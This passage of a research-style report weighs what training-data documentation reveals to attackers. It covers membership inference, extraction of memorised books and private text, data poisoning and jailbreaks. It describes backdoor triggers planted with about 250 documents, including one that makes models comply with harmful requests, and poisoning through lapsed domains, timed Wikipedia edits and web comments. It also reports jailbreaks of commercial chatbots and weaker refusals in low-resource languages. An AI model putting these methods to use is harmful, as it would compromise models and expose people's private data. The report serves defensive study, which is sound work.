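Several papers reported much better results on language models than Duan and colleagues did, with AUCs above 0.7. The researchers often did not know exactly what was in the training data, so they counted articles from before the model's cutoff (the date when its developer stopped collecting data) as members and later articles as non-members.

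But old and new articles also differ in ways other than membership. An article from 2023 may mention people, products and events that did not exist in 2020. A model trained on data from 2020 will predict those words badly, so the article's loss will be high. An old article that the developer never used won't contain those words, so the attack may well misclassify it as a member.

Duan and colleagues showed this by keeping the same members, Wikipedia articles from before March 2020, and replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of the reference-model attack on the largest Pythia model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The new articles also shared far fewer seven-word sequences with the training data, an average of 13.9%.

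*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reached the same conclusion about Min-K% Prob, a well-known attack that uses only the words to which a model assigned the lowest probability. The attack did not reliably tell members from non-members on Pythia's own training and validation sets, which cover the same period, because it had been detecting when the text was written.

An attacker who knows that Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024 can still rule out a Gazette article from 2025 without querying the model. But neither the cutoff date nor an attack that only detects dates can help them tell which of two articles from 2016 was used. A novelist who wants to prove that a developer used their book has the same problem. If the test gives their 2015 novel a higher score than a batch of novels from 2026, the difference may come entirely from the dates.

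Publishing collection dates makes this mistake easier to avoid, because researchers can then choose non-members from the same period as the training data. An attacker learns little from the dates that they couldn't learn by asking the model about recent events.

### Whether membership reveals anything else

Domingo-Ferrer, who also criticised the census reconstruction, argues that even a successful attack would rarely tell the attacker anything important. In his example, an attacker called Alice wants to know about her neighbour Neil.

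He assumes that Alice knows only some facts about Neil, such as his age, job and postcode. If she finds that a record with those details was in the training data, it might belong to someone else who shares them. She can rule this out only if the data is exhaustive, meaning it covers everyone in the population. But then she already knows that Neil is in it, so she learns nothing new by finding his record.

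Alice might hope to learn something else about Neil, such as his income. Domingo-Ferrer next argues that she can do so only if all the records that match what she knows show the same income. If one matching person earns €20,000 and another earns €90,000, she can't tell which is Neil. He concludes that membership inference hardly ever reveals such a fact with certainty, because training data is rarely exhaustive and incomes vary.

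Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 influential attacks on classifiers, models that sort things into categories. They counted an attack as reliable if it was right about at least 95% of the records it flagged when only 10% of candidates were members. Sixteen of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset they examined met this standard. One attack was right about 97% of flagged records when half the candidates were members, but only 78% under the more realistic assumption of 10%. No attack met the standard while also requiring few enough resources and working against an accurate model that had not overfitted, meaning one that performed about as well on new data as on its training data. They conclude that developers often sacrifice too much accuracy to defences such as differential privacy.

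The premise about lookalikes is convincing for a table with a few columns but much weaker for data that identifies someone by itself. Homer and colleagues did not need an exhaustive study, because a detailed DNA profile belongs to one person or a pair of identical twins. A long passage of original writing can be almost as distinctive. Jebreel and colleagues leave language models to future work, so their review does not settle the question for text.

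The demand for certainty is also very strict, because an insurer or employer might act on a probability of 91%, or even 53%. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that an uncertain result could prompt further investigation, but they think the person could still deny that their record was used. Being able to deny it protects someone accused in court better than a job applicant who never gets a reply.

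Both papers make an exception when everyone in the data shares a sensitive condition, as in NIST's example of the rare-disease study. Jebreel and colleagues also mention addiction treatment programmes.

### Posts from an addiction forum

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a support chatbot on 30,000 posts from a private forum for people recovering from addiction. In one post, a teacher using a pseudonym introduces themselves with a paragraph about restoring an old boat, which they had also written for their school's newsletter. The head of the school becomes suspicious and tests whether the paragraph was in the chatbot's training data.

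Most people with an addiction never post on the forum, but this hardly protects the teacher, because nobody else is likely to have written the same paragraph. The variety of the records doesn't help much either, because users differ in age, income and interests but almost all of them have experience of addiction. Some may be relatives or counsellors, so there is still a little doubt.

The better defence is that the newsletter is also on the school's website, so the pretrained model the chatbot's developer started from might have learned the paragraph there. If the head can query that model, they can run the same test on it. If only the chatbot tests positive, that would suggest it learned the paragraph from the forum.

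If the head starts with a 10% suspicion and uses the test from the table, a positive result raises it to 53%. The test might well be stronger against a fine-tuned model. The teacher could deny it only if they knew that someone had asked.

This attack depends heavily on documentation, because a positive result means something only if the head knows what the chatbot's data contained. If the developer names the forum, the head learns that the teacher has a history of addiction, but if the developer writes "online discussions about health", the head learns only that the teacher took part in one. Membership would reveal even less if the chatbot were a general model trained on trillions of words from the web. The developer could then name the forum among thousands of other sources without telling the head where the paragraph came from.

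The vaguer description would keep the forum's users from learning that the developer had taken their posts. The developer could tell them through the forum, without naming the forum in a public summary.

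## Extraction: recovering training text from a model

In extraction, an attacker tries to get training text out of the model rather than test text they already have, as in membership inference. The head of the school in the last example had a copy of the teacher's paragraph, but someone who extracted posts from the chatbot could read things the teacher had written only on the forum.

### Used, memorised and extractable

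A model has memorised a text if its weights store enough of it to make those exact words unusually probable. The text is extractable if someone can get the model to output it. Every extractable text is memorised, and every memorised text was in the training data in some form, but not every training text is memorised, and not every memorised text is extractable. Training once on the Harbour Gazette's court report might make a model slightly better at predicting it, and a membership inference attack might detect this even if the model could not output a sentence of the report. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, a failed extraction is therefore no evidence that a developer did not use a text.

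They also found text that a model had memorised but that nobody could realistically extract. For one book, they could attribute a passage to memorisation even if Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with public weights, gave it a probability of only 10⁻²⁷. The model gave even lower probabilities to comparable text it had never seen. They propose calling a text extractable only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

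The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, which is long enough to make a lucky match very unlikely. A newer measure is the probability p that the model produces the exact ending when it chooses its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do:

p = Pr(token 1 | opening) × Pr(token 2 | opening and token 1) × … × Pr(token 50 | everything before it)

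The probability p that a model generates a particular 50-token passage exactly is small unless the model has memorised the passage. Even if each correct token had a 90% chance, p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The most likely continuation from an early Llama model differed slightly from the novel, so the model failed the usual test. But the model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation on each attempt, so an attacker who tried ten times would have a 79% chance of getting it at least once. If near-exact continuations also count, the chance per attempt rises to at least 35.8%.

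An attacker who tries ten times may get several different endings and not know which is real. This is a much bigger problem for the attacker when the text is a private letter than when it is a famous novel, which they can look up.

### From fragments to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's contact details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT with prompts unrelated to that text. The longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters. The team did not have OpenAI's training data, so they searched for exact matches of at least 50 tokens between ChatGPT's output and a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used.

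Later studies recovered whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The researchers measured p for overlapping passages throughout each book and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average, but almost all of *1984*. Passages with at least a 50% chance of extraction covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book and 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books. Starting from the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

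They also tested Llama models on four books published after Meta had finished collecting data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold, so the method was not just detecting good guesses.

Those models had public weights and no chatbot training. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried 13 books on four commercial systems in August and September 2025. The only text they supplied from each book was a short passage from its beginning, and they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These were their results for the first Harry Potter book:

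| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of generating the text | Needed a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The table doesn't show which system was safest, because the researchers used different settings for each. Harry Potter was an extreme case, and most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025 and recovered none of it from any system. They told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

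These results matter more as evidence in copyright cases, and as a warning about private text that nobody can buy or download, than as a way to pirate books. Few readers would pay $120 for an imperfect copy of a children's book, and there are easier ways to pirate one, according to the 2025 study of open models.

### Repetition, size and deduplication

Larger models tend to memorise more. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the same 33.6 billion tokens. The smallest, with about 350 million parameters, could complete 76,648 of the tested passages word for word. A model eight times as large could complete 175,813, 2.3 times as many. This pattern does not hold for every book. At the 50% threshold, a 12-billion-parameter model had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama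 3.1 70B.

Repetition helps explain why models memorise some texts and not others. Excerpts and quotations from popular books appear all over the web. The seven largest models in the study of 200 books had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that people often quote online. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found many software licences and other boilerplate among the documents that a small model had memorised from its training data.

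In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues reported that deduplicating training data made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. But deduplication has to catch near-copies as well as exact ones. Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of the passages their models had memorised and trained new models from scratch, yet the new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

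A developer can undo some of the benefit by repeating its best pages in the training data, as Olmo 3's developers did. If the court report was one of those pages, it would be easier to extract than an article that appeared only once.

### What documentation gives an attacker

An attacker has to know which text to look for before using its opening as a prompt. If a developer names Books3, the attacker can find the books and copy their openings, whereas they would have to guess which books to try from a description like "licensed books". Longer openings also work better. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

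But anyone who can supply 800 tokens of context at points throughout *Beloved* already has the book. Naming a public source reveals no new text, and attackers can often guess that a developer used it. Ahmed and colleagues managed without a list of the data behind the four commercial systems by choosing mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. For public text, documentation is probably more useful to a copyright holder looking for evidence than to an attacker.

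A private source is different because attackers cannot read it elsewhere. If a developer names a hospital's letters or an addiction forum as a training source, attackers learn that the model may contain something worth extracting. They may also guess how the records are worded, since hospitals and companies often use standard forms.

In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues measured how much such context helps an attacker who can also poison the data. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia, to which they had added a secret, random six-digit number after a passage of 125 tokens. The attacker knew the passage and ranked all million possible numbers by how strongly the model favoured them. The attacker found half of the secret numbers within 9,018 guesses without poisoning, and within 230 after planting 64 sentences in the training data.

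The second figure assumes that the attacker also chose the passage before the secret. When the attacker knew the passage but couldn't choose it, planting text reduced the average number of guesses by a factor of only about 3.5. Planting text helped only if the attacker knew at least the 8 tokens, or about six English words, immediately before the secret.

An attacker could easily know six words of a standard form. If a developer publishes a sample of customer records with the account numbers blacked out, the words just before each blank could be all the context an attacker needs to extract the numbers from the model. An invented example with different wording would show the public what kind of records the developer used without revealing that context.

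These models were tiny, and 64 planted sentences made up about 0.3% of their data, so the numbers may not apply to a model trained on trillions of tokens. The experiments are closer to fine-tuning. The addiction forum's 30,000 posts would also come to about 3 million tokens if they averaged 100 tokens each. As with any poisoning, naming the forum after training would help an attacker only against a later model.

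Domingo-Ferrer compares recovering a record by trying every possibility to guessing an encryption key. This is not feasible if the record contains 64 bits of information or more. Long random passwords are therefore hard to recover this way, but a six-digit number contains only about 20 bits. The limit does not rule out recovering memorised prose either, because the model supplies the likely words and the attacker does not have to try every combination.

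Other details in a developer's documentation could also help with extraction:

| What the developer discloses | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Total size, or broad types of content | Very little |
| How many times each document appeared | Start with the documents the model is most likely to have memorised |
| Which private sources it used for fine-tuning | Concentrate on the models and subjects most likely to yield private text |
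| Yes-or-no answers about single documents | Check which of several extracted versions is real |

The last row describes a drawback of membership access. An attacker who has extracted ten versions of a private letter could submit each one and keep the version that receives a "yes". The risk is much lower if the service covers only published works.

### What a recited passage proves

A novelist who gets a model to reproduce their book may want to use the result in court. The output counts as extraction only if the passage came from the training data, but a completion shows only that the model can produce the words.

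Liu and colleagues showed that a model can complete a text whose exact wording was not in its training data. They deleted the exact wording of some passages from the data and retrained their models, which still completed those passages. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on altered copies of recent texts that were almost certainly not in the models' earlier training data. In some copies, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete one of the texts word for word, although the fine-tuning data contained no sequence from it long enough for a normal search to look for.

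Liu and colleagues found near-copies in the original training data for every deleted passage they investigated, so their results don't mean that models invent novels that happen to match existing ones. After the strictest filtering, the passages the models could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Cooper and colleagues treat near-copies as part of the training data, which removes much of the apparent contradiction.

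A long, distinctive match is therefore still strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, but weaker evidence of where the developer got it. If a model reproduces the Gazette's court report, the developer may have collected the article from another site that reprinted it, and could truthfully say that it took nothing from the Gazette's site. The editor would need the developer's records to establish the source.

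Short matches prove much less. Cooper and colleagues recommend testing the model on similar texts that it cannot have seen. If N such texts serve as the comparison, the chance of a false alarm is:

(1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 comparison texts scores as high as the novelist's passage, this figure is 1%. In one test on Wikipedia, a model reproduced ten-token endings it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were just good predictions. One suggestion is to take comparison texts from after the model's cutoff. But the work on membership inference showed that newer articles are harder to predict for reasons besides their absence from the training data, so the true share of false alarms could be higher.

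*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows what can go wrong without such a comparison. The paper describes fine-tuning three leading models on books by particular novelists, then testing them on 81 other books. It reports that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages, which could have revealed some of the wording.

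Cooper's objections to the published method are convincing, even though Cooper co-wrote several of the competing studies. They do not apply to the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of consecutive words and which Cooper accepts as genuine. Cooper also thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorised text, so the 85–90% figure is unsupported rather than disproved. This distinction matters because people considering lawsuits have asked Cooper about citing the study.

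Extraction could also help outsiders check a developer's summary of its training data. If a model reproduces long passages that appear only in a source the summary omits, the summary is probably incomplete. But auditors need to know which texts to test. Shen and colleagues note that without this knowledge, it is very difficult to confirm that a developer has reported everything.

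## Data poisoning: what an attacker gains from knowing sources, dates and filters

To poison a future model, an attacker has to get text or images into its training data. Knowing where the developer gets its data, when it collects it and what it filters out would help them do this. Documentation can cover all of these details, but some are much more useful to an attacker than others.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

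Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a small, fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would be about 8 million newspaper articles. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, and was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

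The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the researchers continued training a half-trained Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned two chatbot models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened that attack.

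A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to measure but does limited damage. Souly and colleagues tested the more dangerous backdoor, which unlocked harmful answers, only in fine-tuning. An attacker would probably need access to data prepared by the developer or its contractors to plant a backdoor at that stage. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

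Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem to. It says the hard part is getting documents into the training data, not writing enough of them, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. If Anthropic is right, documenting sources, dates and filters could matter a good deal, because all three affect which documents get in.

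### Sources: buying lapsed web addresses

Some public datasets, including LAION's, are lists of links to images, so anyone who downloads the images gets whatever is at those addresses that day. If the Harbour Gazette closed and let its domain name expire, anyone could buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could do this.

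All ten datasets in the study included images on lapsed domains. The share of images on such domains ranged from 0.29% to 6.48% and was highest in the oldest datasets. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an early LAION dataset of about 400 million images, for $60 a year or less. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the domains expired during that time.

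To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and recorded the requests. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned nothing. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing any captions. A model trained on this copy gave 60% of the target pictures the wrong label the researchers chose. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag about 90% of a set of harmless pictures as unsafe.

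This attack needed the public list, because without it an attacker would have had to guess which lapsed domains a dataset used. But the list was dangerous only because the images it linked to could still change. Olmo 3's developers released the text itself, so buying a lapsed domain today would not alter their dataset. The European form's list of crawled websites is also less dangerous than LAION's links, because the developer has already copied those pages.

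### Dates: editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. However, developers generally use periodic copies of the site, called snapshots. Carlini and colleagues found that English Wikipedia began its snapshots on fixed days and copied the articles in a predictable order. They could usually estimate when a particular article would be copied to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made shortly before that time could stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reversed it on the live site.

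The researchers used Wikipedia's records to calculate how often the attack would work, without making any edits. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict, and multilingual training sets often rely heavily on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

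This attack requires timing to within about an hour. The European form requires dates only to the month, which is far too coarse, and even an exact day would be of limited use. The precise times came from Wikipedia, so a model developer could not have hidden them by leaving dates out of its summary.

Crawl dates help an attacker even less where nobody removes poisoned text. A comment on a neglected blog may stay up for years, so the attacker can wait for a crawler to arrive. Announcing a future crawl of a well-moderated site would help attackers more than publishing the dates of a past one.

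### Filters: following a comment into the training data

A planted document also has to survive the developer's processing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments that an attacker posted automatically across the web would survive it. They assumed that the attacker had no list of sources and did not know which pages a developer would crawl, but could run any filtering tools that developers had published.

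They calculated the chance of inclusion by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first probability, they examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl collection and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in stored copies of the pages with poisoned ones, which were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real websites. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

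The researchers then applied the filters published with Olmo 3. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. Overall, 5.5% of the pages survived filtering, compared with 7.2% when they had their original comments. The result is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

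At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools.

The attack could be harder, judging by other figures in the study. In a larger count, only about 23% of the pages with comment sections let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try roughly 820,000 pages. Some sites also block automated comments in ways that a stored copy of a page does not show.

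The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study were also much longer than these comments, averaging 1,680 tokens each rather than about 50. That many comments would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison instead of 420,000. Nobody has shown that so little text can install a backdoor, so 190,000 pages is probably an underestimate.

Attackers can also waste effort on a method that never works. Graf and colleagues looked for text from automated advertising networks in Common Crawl and found none in more than a million advertising slots. Web pages load these adverts separately, so their text does not end up in the saved page.

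### Which disclosures could raise the odds

The formula also shows where documentation could help an attacker most. The last column below shows how many pages the attacker would have to try if everything passed that row's stage and the other two probabilities stayed the same. Without any such change, the attacker would have to try 190,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that passed | Disclosure that could help | Pages to try if everything passed |
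|---|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% | None, because any visitor can see the comment section | 6,300 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | The name and version of the extraction tool | 134,000 |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | The filters' rules, thresholds and code | 10,000 |

These are upper limits on what an attacker could gain, and no disclosure is likely to reach them. Knowing which extraction tool was used could reduce the attacker's work by less than a third. Knowing the filters could in theory reduce it by about 95%, so the filters are more important to examine.

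Graf and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit public filters by having a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. The rewritten comments did not survive filtering significantly more often, probably because the filters score a whole page and a short comment is only a small part of it. An attacker might do better by using the filters to choose pages instead of words, but the researchers did not test that.

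The formula omits the chance that a developer collects the page, since every page in the sample was already in Common Crawl. An attacker could use a list of sources to raise that chance. The list adds little if the developer uses Common Crawl, because the index is public. But if the developer has its own crawler, the list shows which websites it has crawled and may crawl again.

Knowing a source helps an attacker only if they can add text to it. Naming a public forum therefore gives an outsider many more opportunities than naming a publisher's licensed archive. Graf and colleagues are especially concerned about languages with little text online, because an attacker could supply a larger share of it. If a developer's Irish data came mainly from three small forums, naming them would help an attacker much more than naming three large English-language newspapers would.

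Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can easily learn about the sources and tools behind open datasets, but they leave open how much this knowledge would improve an attack. Their main estimate shows that a poisoner can get some material into a dataset without a source list, so withholding the list would not prevent this kind of attack.

### How much poison survives instruction tuning

Text that gets into the training data may not change the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data preferred the attacker's version slightly more than half the time.

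The researchers repeated the test after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to answer requests. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Poison as a share of tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
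| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The larger model learned more from the small amount of poisoned data but kept little of the effect after tuning. When the poisoned data had no labels such as "Q" and "A" to mark it as a question and answer, the effect on the largest model disappeared.

The smallest dose, 0.001% of the training data, was about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or roughly 10,000 comments. With a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many comments into the data, and the effect mostly vanished after tuning.

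This is good evidence that one kind of poison fades in small models, but a backdoor with a trigger might last longer. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, though nobody has settled the question for the largest models.

### Searching open data for poison

Openness can also help defenders. Carlini and colleagues found the problem of lapsed domains because they could read the public lists. They warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image. The hash no longer matches if even one pixel changes, so downloaders can discard replaced images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. But three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes.

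The public lists also let researchers look for past attacks, which outsiders could not have done with a closed dataset. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now supplied different images, but found no sign of deliberate poisoning. The closest match was a domain whose new owner served adverts.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend a public record of the links, captions and hashes in each dataset. Users could then compare their copies and notice if a maintainer's hacked systems had sent a poisoned version to only one group.

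Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must choose what to insert before defenders examine the data and the trained model. Publishing the data lets more defenders examine it.

Zingg and colleagues reply that poison is hard to find even when anyone can inspect the training data. Olmo 3's data includes roughly 3.15 billion distinct web documents, so 250 poisoned documents would be about one in every 12.6 million. The poisoned documents may also look harmless, and researchers have shown that an attacker could encrypt the planted behaviour so that only the trigger unlocks it.

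In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used poisoned training data to teach models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in that data. They generated other text that would push the model's parameters in the same direction during training as the secret prompt and response would have. This worked when the poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Anyone who searched the data for the secret response would have found nothing. An attacker using this method needs to know the model's design and its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so publishing those details could help an attacker.

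Bouaziz and colleagues proposed the technique for data owners who want to prove that a developer trained on their work. The Gazette's editor could in principle plant such text in the newspaper's archive and later test whether a model gives the secret response. A developer searching for poison may therefore find text that a publisher planted to protect itself.

Zingg and colleagues argue convincingly that publishing a dataset does not make it clean. Their argument gives less support to secrecy, because the same poison would be just as hard to find in a closed dataset. Open data is probably most useful once someone has reason to suspect poisoning. If users discover that a particular phrase makes a model behave strangely, researchers can search the data for that phrase and perhaps find which websites it came from. Removing those pages will not reliably repair the existing model, which may need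 retraining, but other developers can leave them out.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer can make poisoning harder without withholding everything about its data.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the source list after collection ends | Poisoning aimed at the current dataset | Attackers can still use the list to predict the next crawl |
| Give months instead of exact times | Edits timed just before a snapshot | Useless if the source publishes its own schedule |
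| Copy pages in random order, or hold them for review | Edits that moderators soon reverse | Does not stop poison that nobody notices |
| Publish a hash beside each address | Changes made after the dataset's creators saw the page | Also rejects harmless changes, and cannot detect earlier poison |
| Keep filter thresholds private | Attackers who test their material in advance | Outsiders cannot reproduce the filtering |

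Outsiders lose little if a developer waits to publish its list until it has finished collecting data, because the list cannot be complete before then. The delay protects against poisoning only if the developer keeps its own copy of the data. LAION also published its list after collecting its links, but every later user had to download the images again.

Disclosing coarse dates also gives attackers little help. A researcher choosing comparison texts from the right period for a membership test usually needs only the month, while an attacker timing an edit to Wikipedia would need the hour.

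Random ordering and delays are defenses mainly for whoever makes the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that copying English Wikipedia in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles from malicious edits. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues calculated that moderators reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism. Attackers could still target articles or languages with few moderators. Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published.

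Hashes protect very well against replaced images, but they also reject images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset that had 3.3 million images in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, yet a strict check would discard them all. Looser hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can get around them.

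Publishing hashes of private documents carries a further risk. Anyone who has a document's exact text can compute its hash and look for a match, so a public list of hashes is a form of membership access and poses the same danger to people whose words came from a private source.

The evidence for keeping filter thresholds private is mixed. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which attackers who knew how a filter worked evaded it, whereas Graf and colleagues gained little by rewriting comments to suit public filters. These results may be compatible, because ordinary quality filters are not designed to detect attacks. Developers therefore have more reason to hide the settings of a filter meant to catch poisoned data than the settings of one that removes short or repetitive pages. They can still explain what each filter is for and how much it removed.

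Some changes to data processing can protect against poisoning regardless of what the attacker knows. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comment sections before extracting text, or comparing several captures of a page and treating newly added comments with suspicion. They also tested rewriting, in which a language model paraphrases web pages to improve their quality. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, but claims favouring one company survived in 65.3%. Removing comments would stop both kinds of poisoning, but would also remove some useful discussion. A developer that removed comments could say so publicly without helping anyone who planned to poison its data through them.

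## Jailbreak discovery: what data documentation reveals about gaps in safety training

A model can learn a language or skill in pretraining that its safety training barely covers. Suppose 0.04% of a developer's 5 trillion pretraining tokens are in Irish. Those 2 billion tokens may be enough for the model to answer questions in Irish. If only 20 of the developer's 500,000 safety examples (0.004%) are in Irish, the language's share of safety training is a tenth of its share of pretraining. The model might then answer a dangerous request in Irish that it would refuse in English. Anyone who had both percentages could spot the mismatch without using the model.

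*Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) called this problem "mismatched generalization" and warned that larger models might make it worse unless developers extended safety training to match. Other researchers soon found that chatbots were more likely to answer harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little text online. Yue Deng and colleagues showed this with MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

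Zingg and colleagues argue that open data could help attackers exploit the mismatch. An attacker could look for languages that are scarce in the pretraining data or missing from the safety data, and try the most promising one first. This matters only if safety training still works poorly in some languages in recent models, and attackers can find those languages more easily by reading the data than by testing the model in each language.

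### How recent models do across languages

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models, mostly from 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was less than half a percentage point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

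The low-resource languages in this test were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which all have tens of millions of speakers. Smaller languages may be less well protected. *LSR* (2026) reports that the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the gap is worst in models built around lower-resource languages, such as the Indian model Sarvam-30B.

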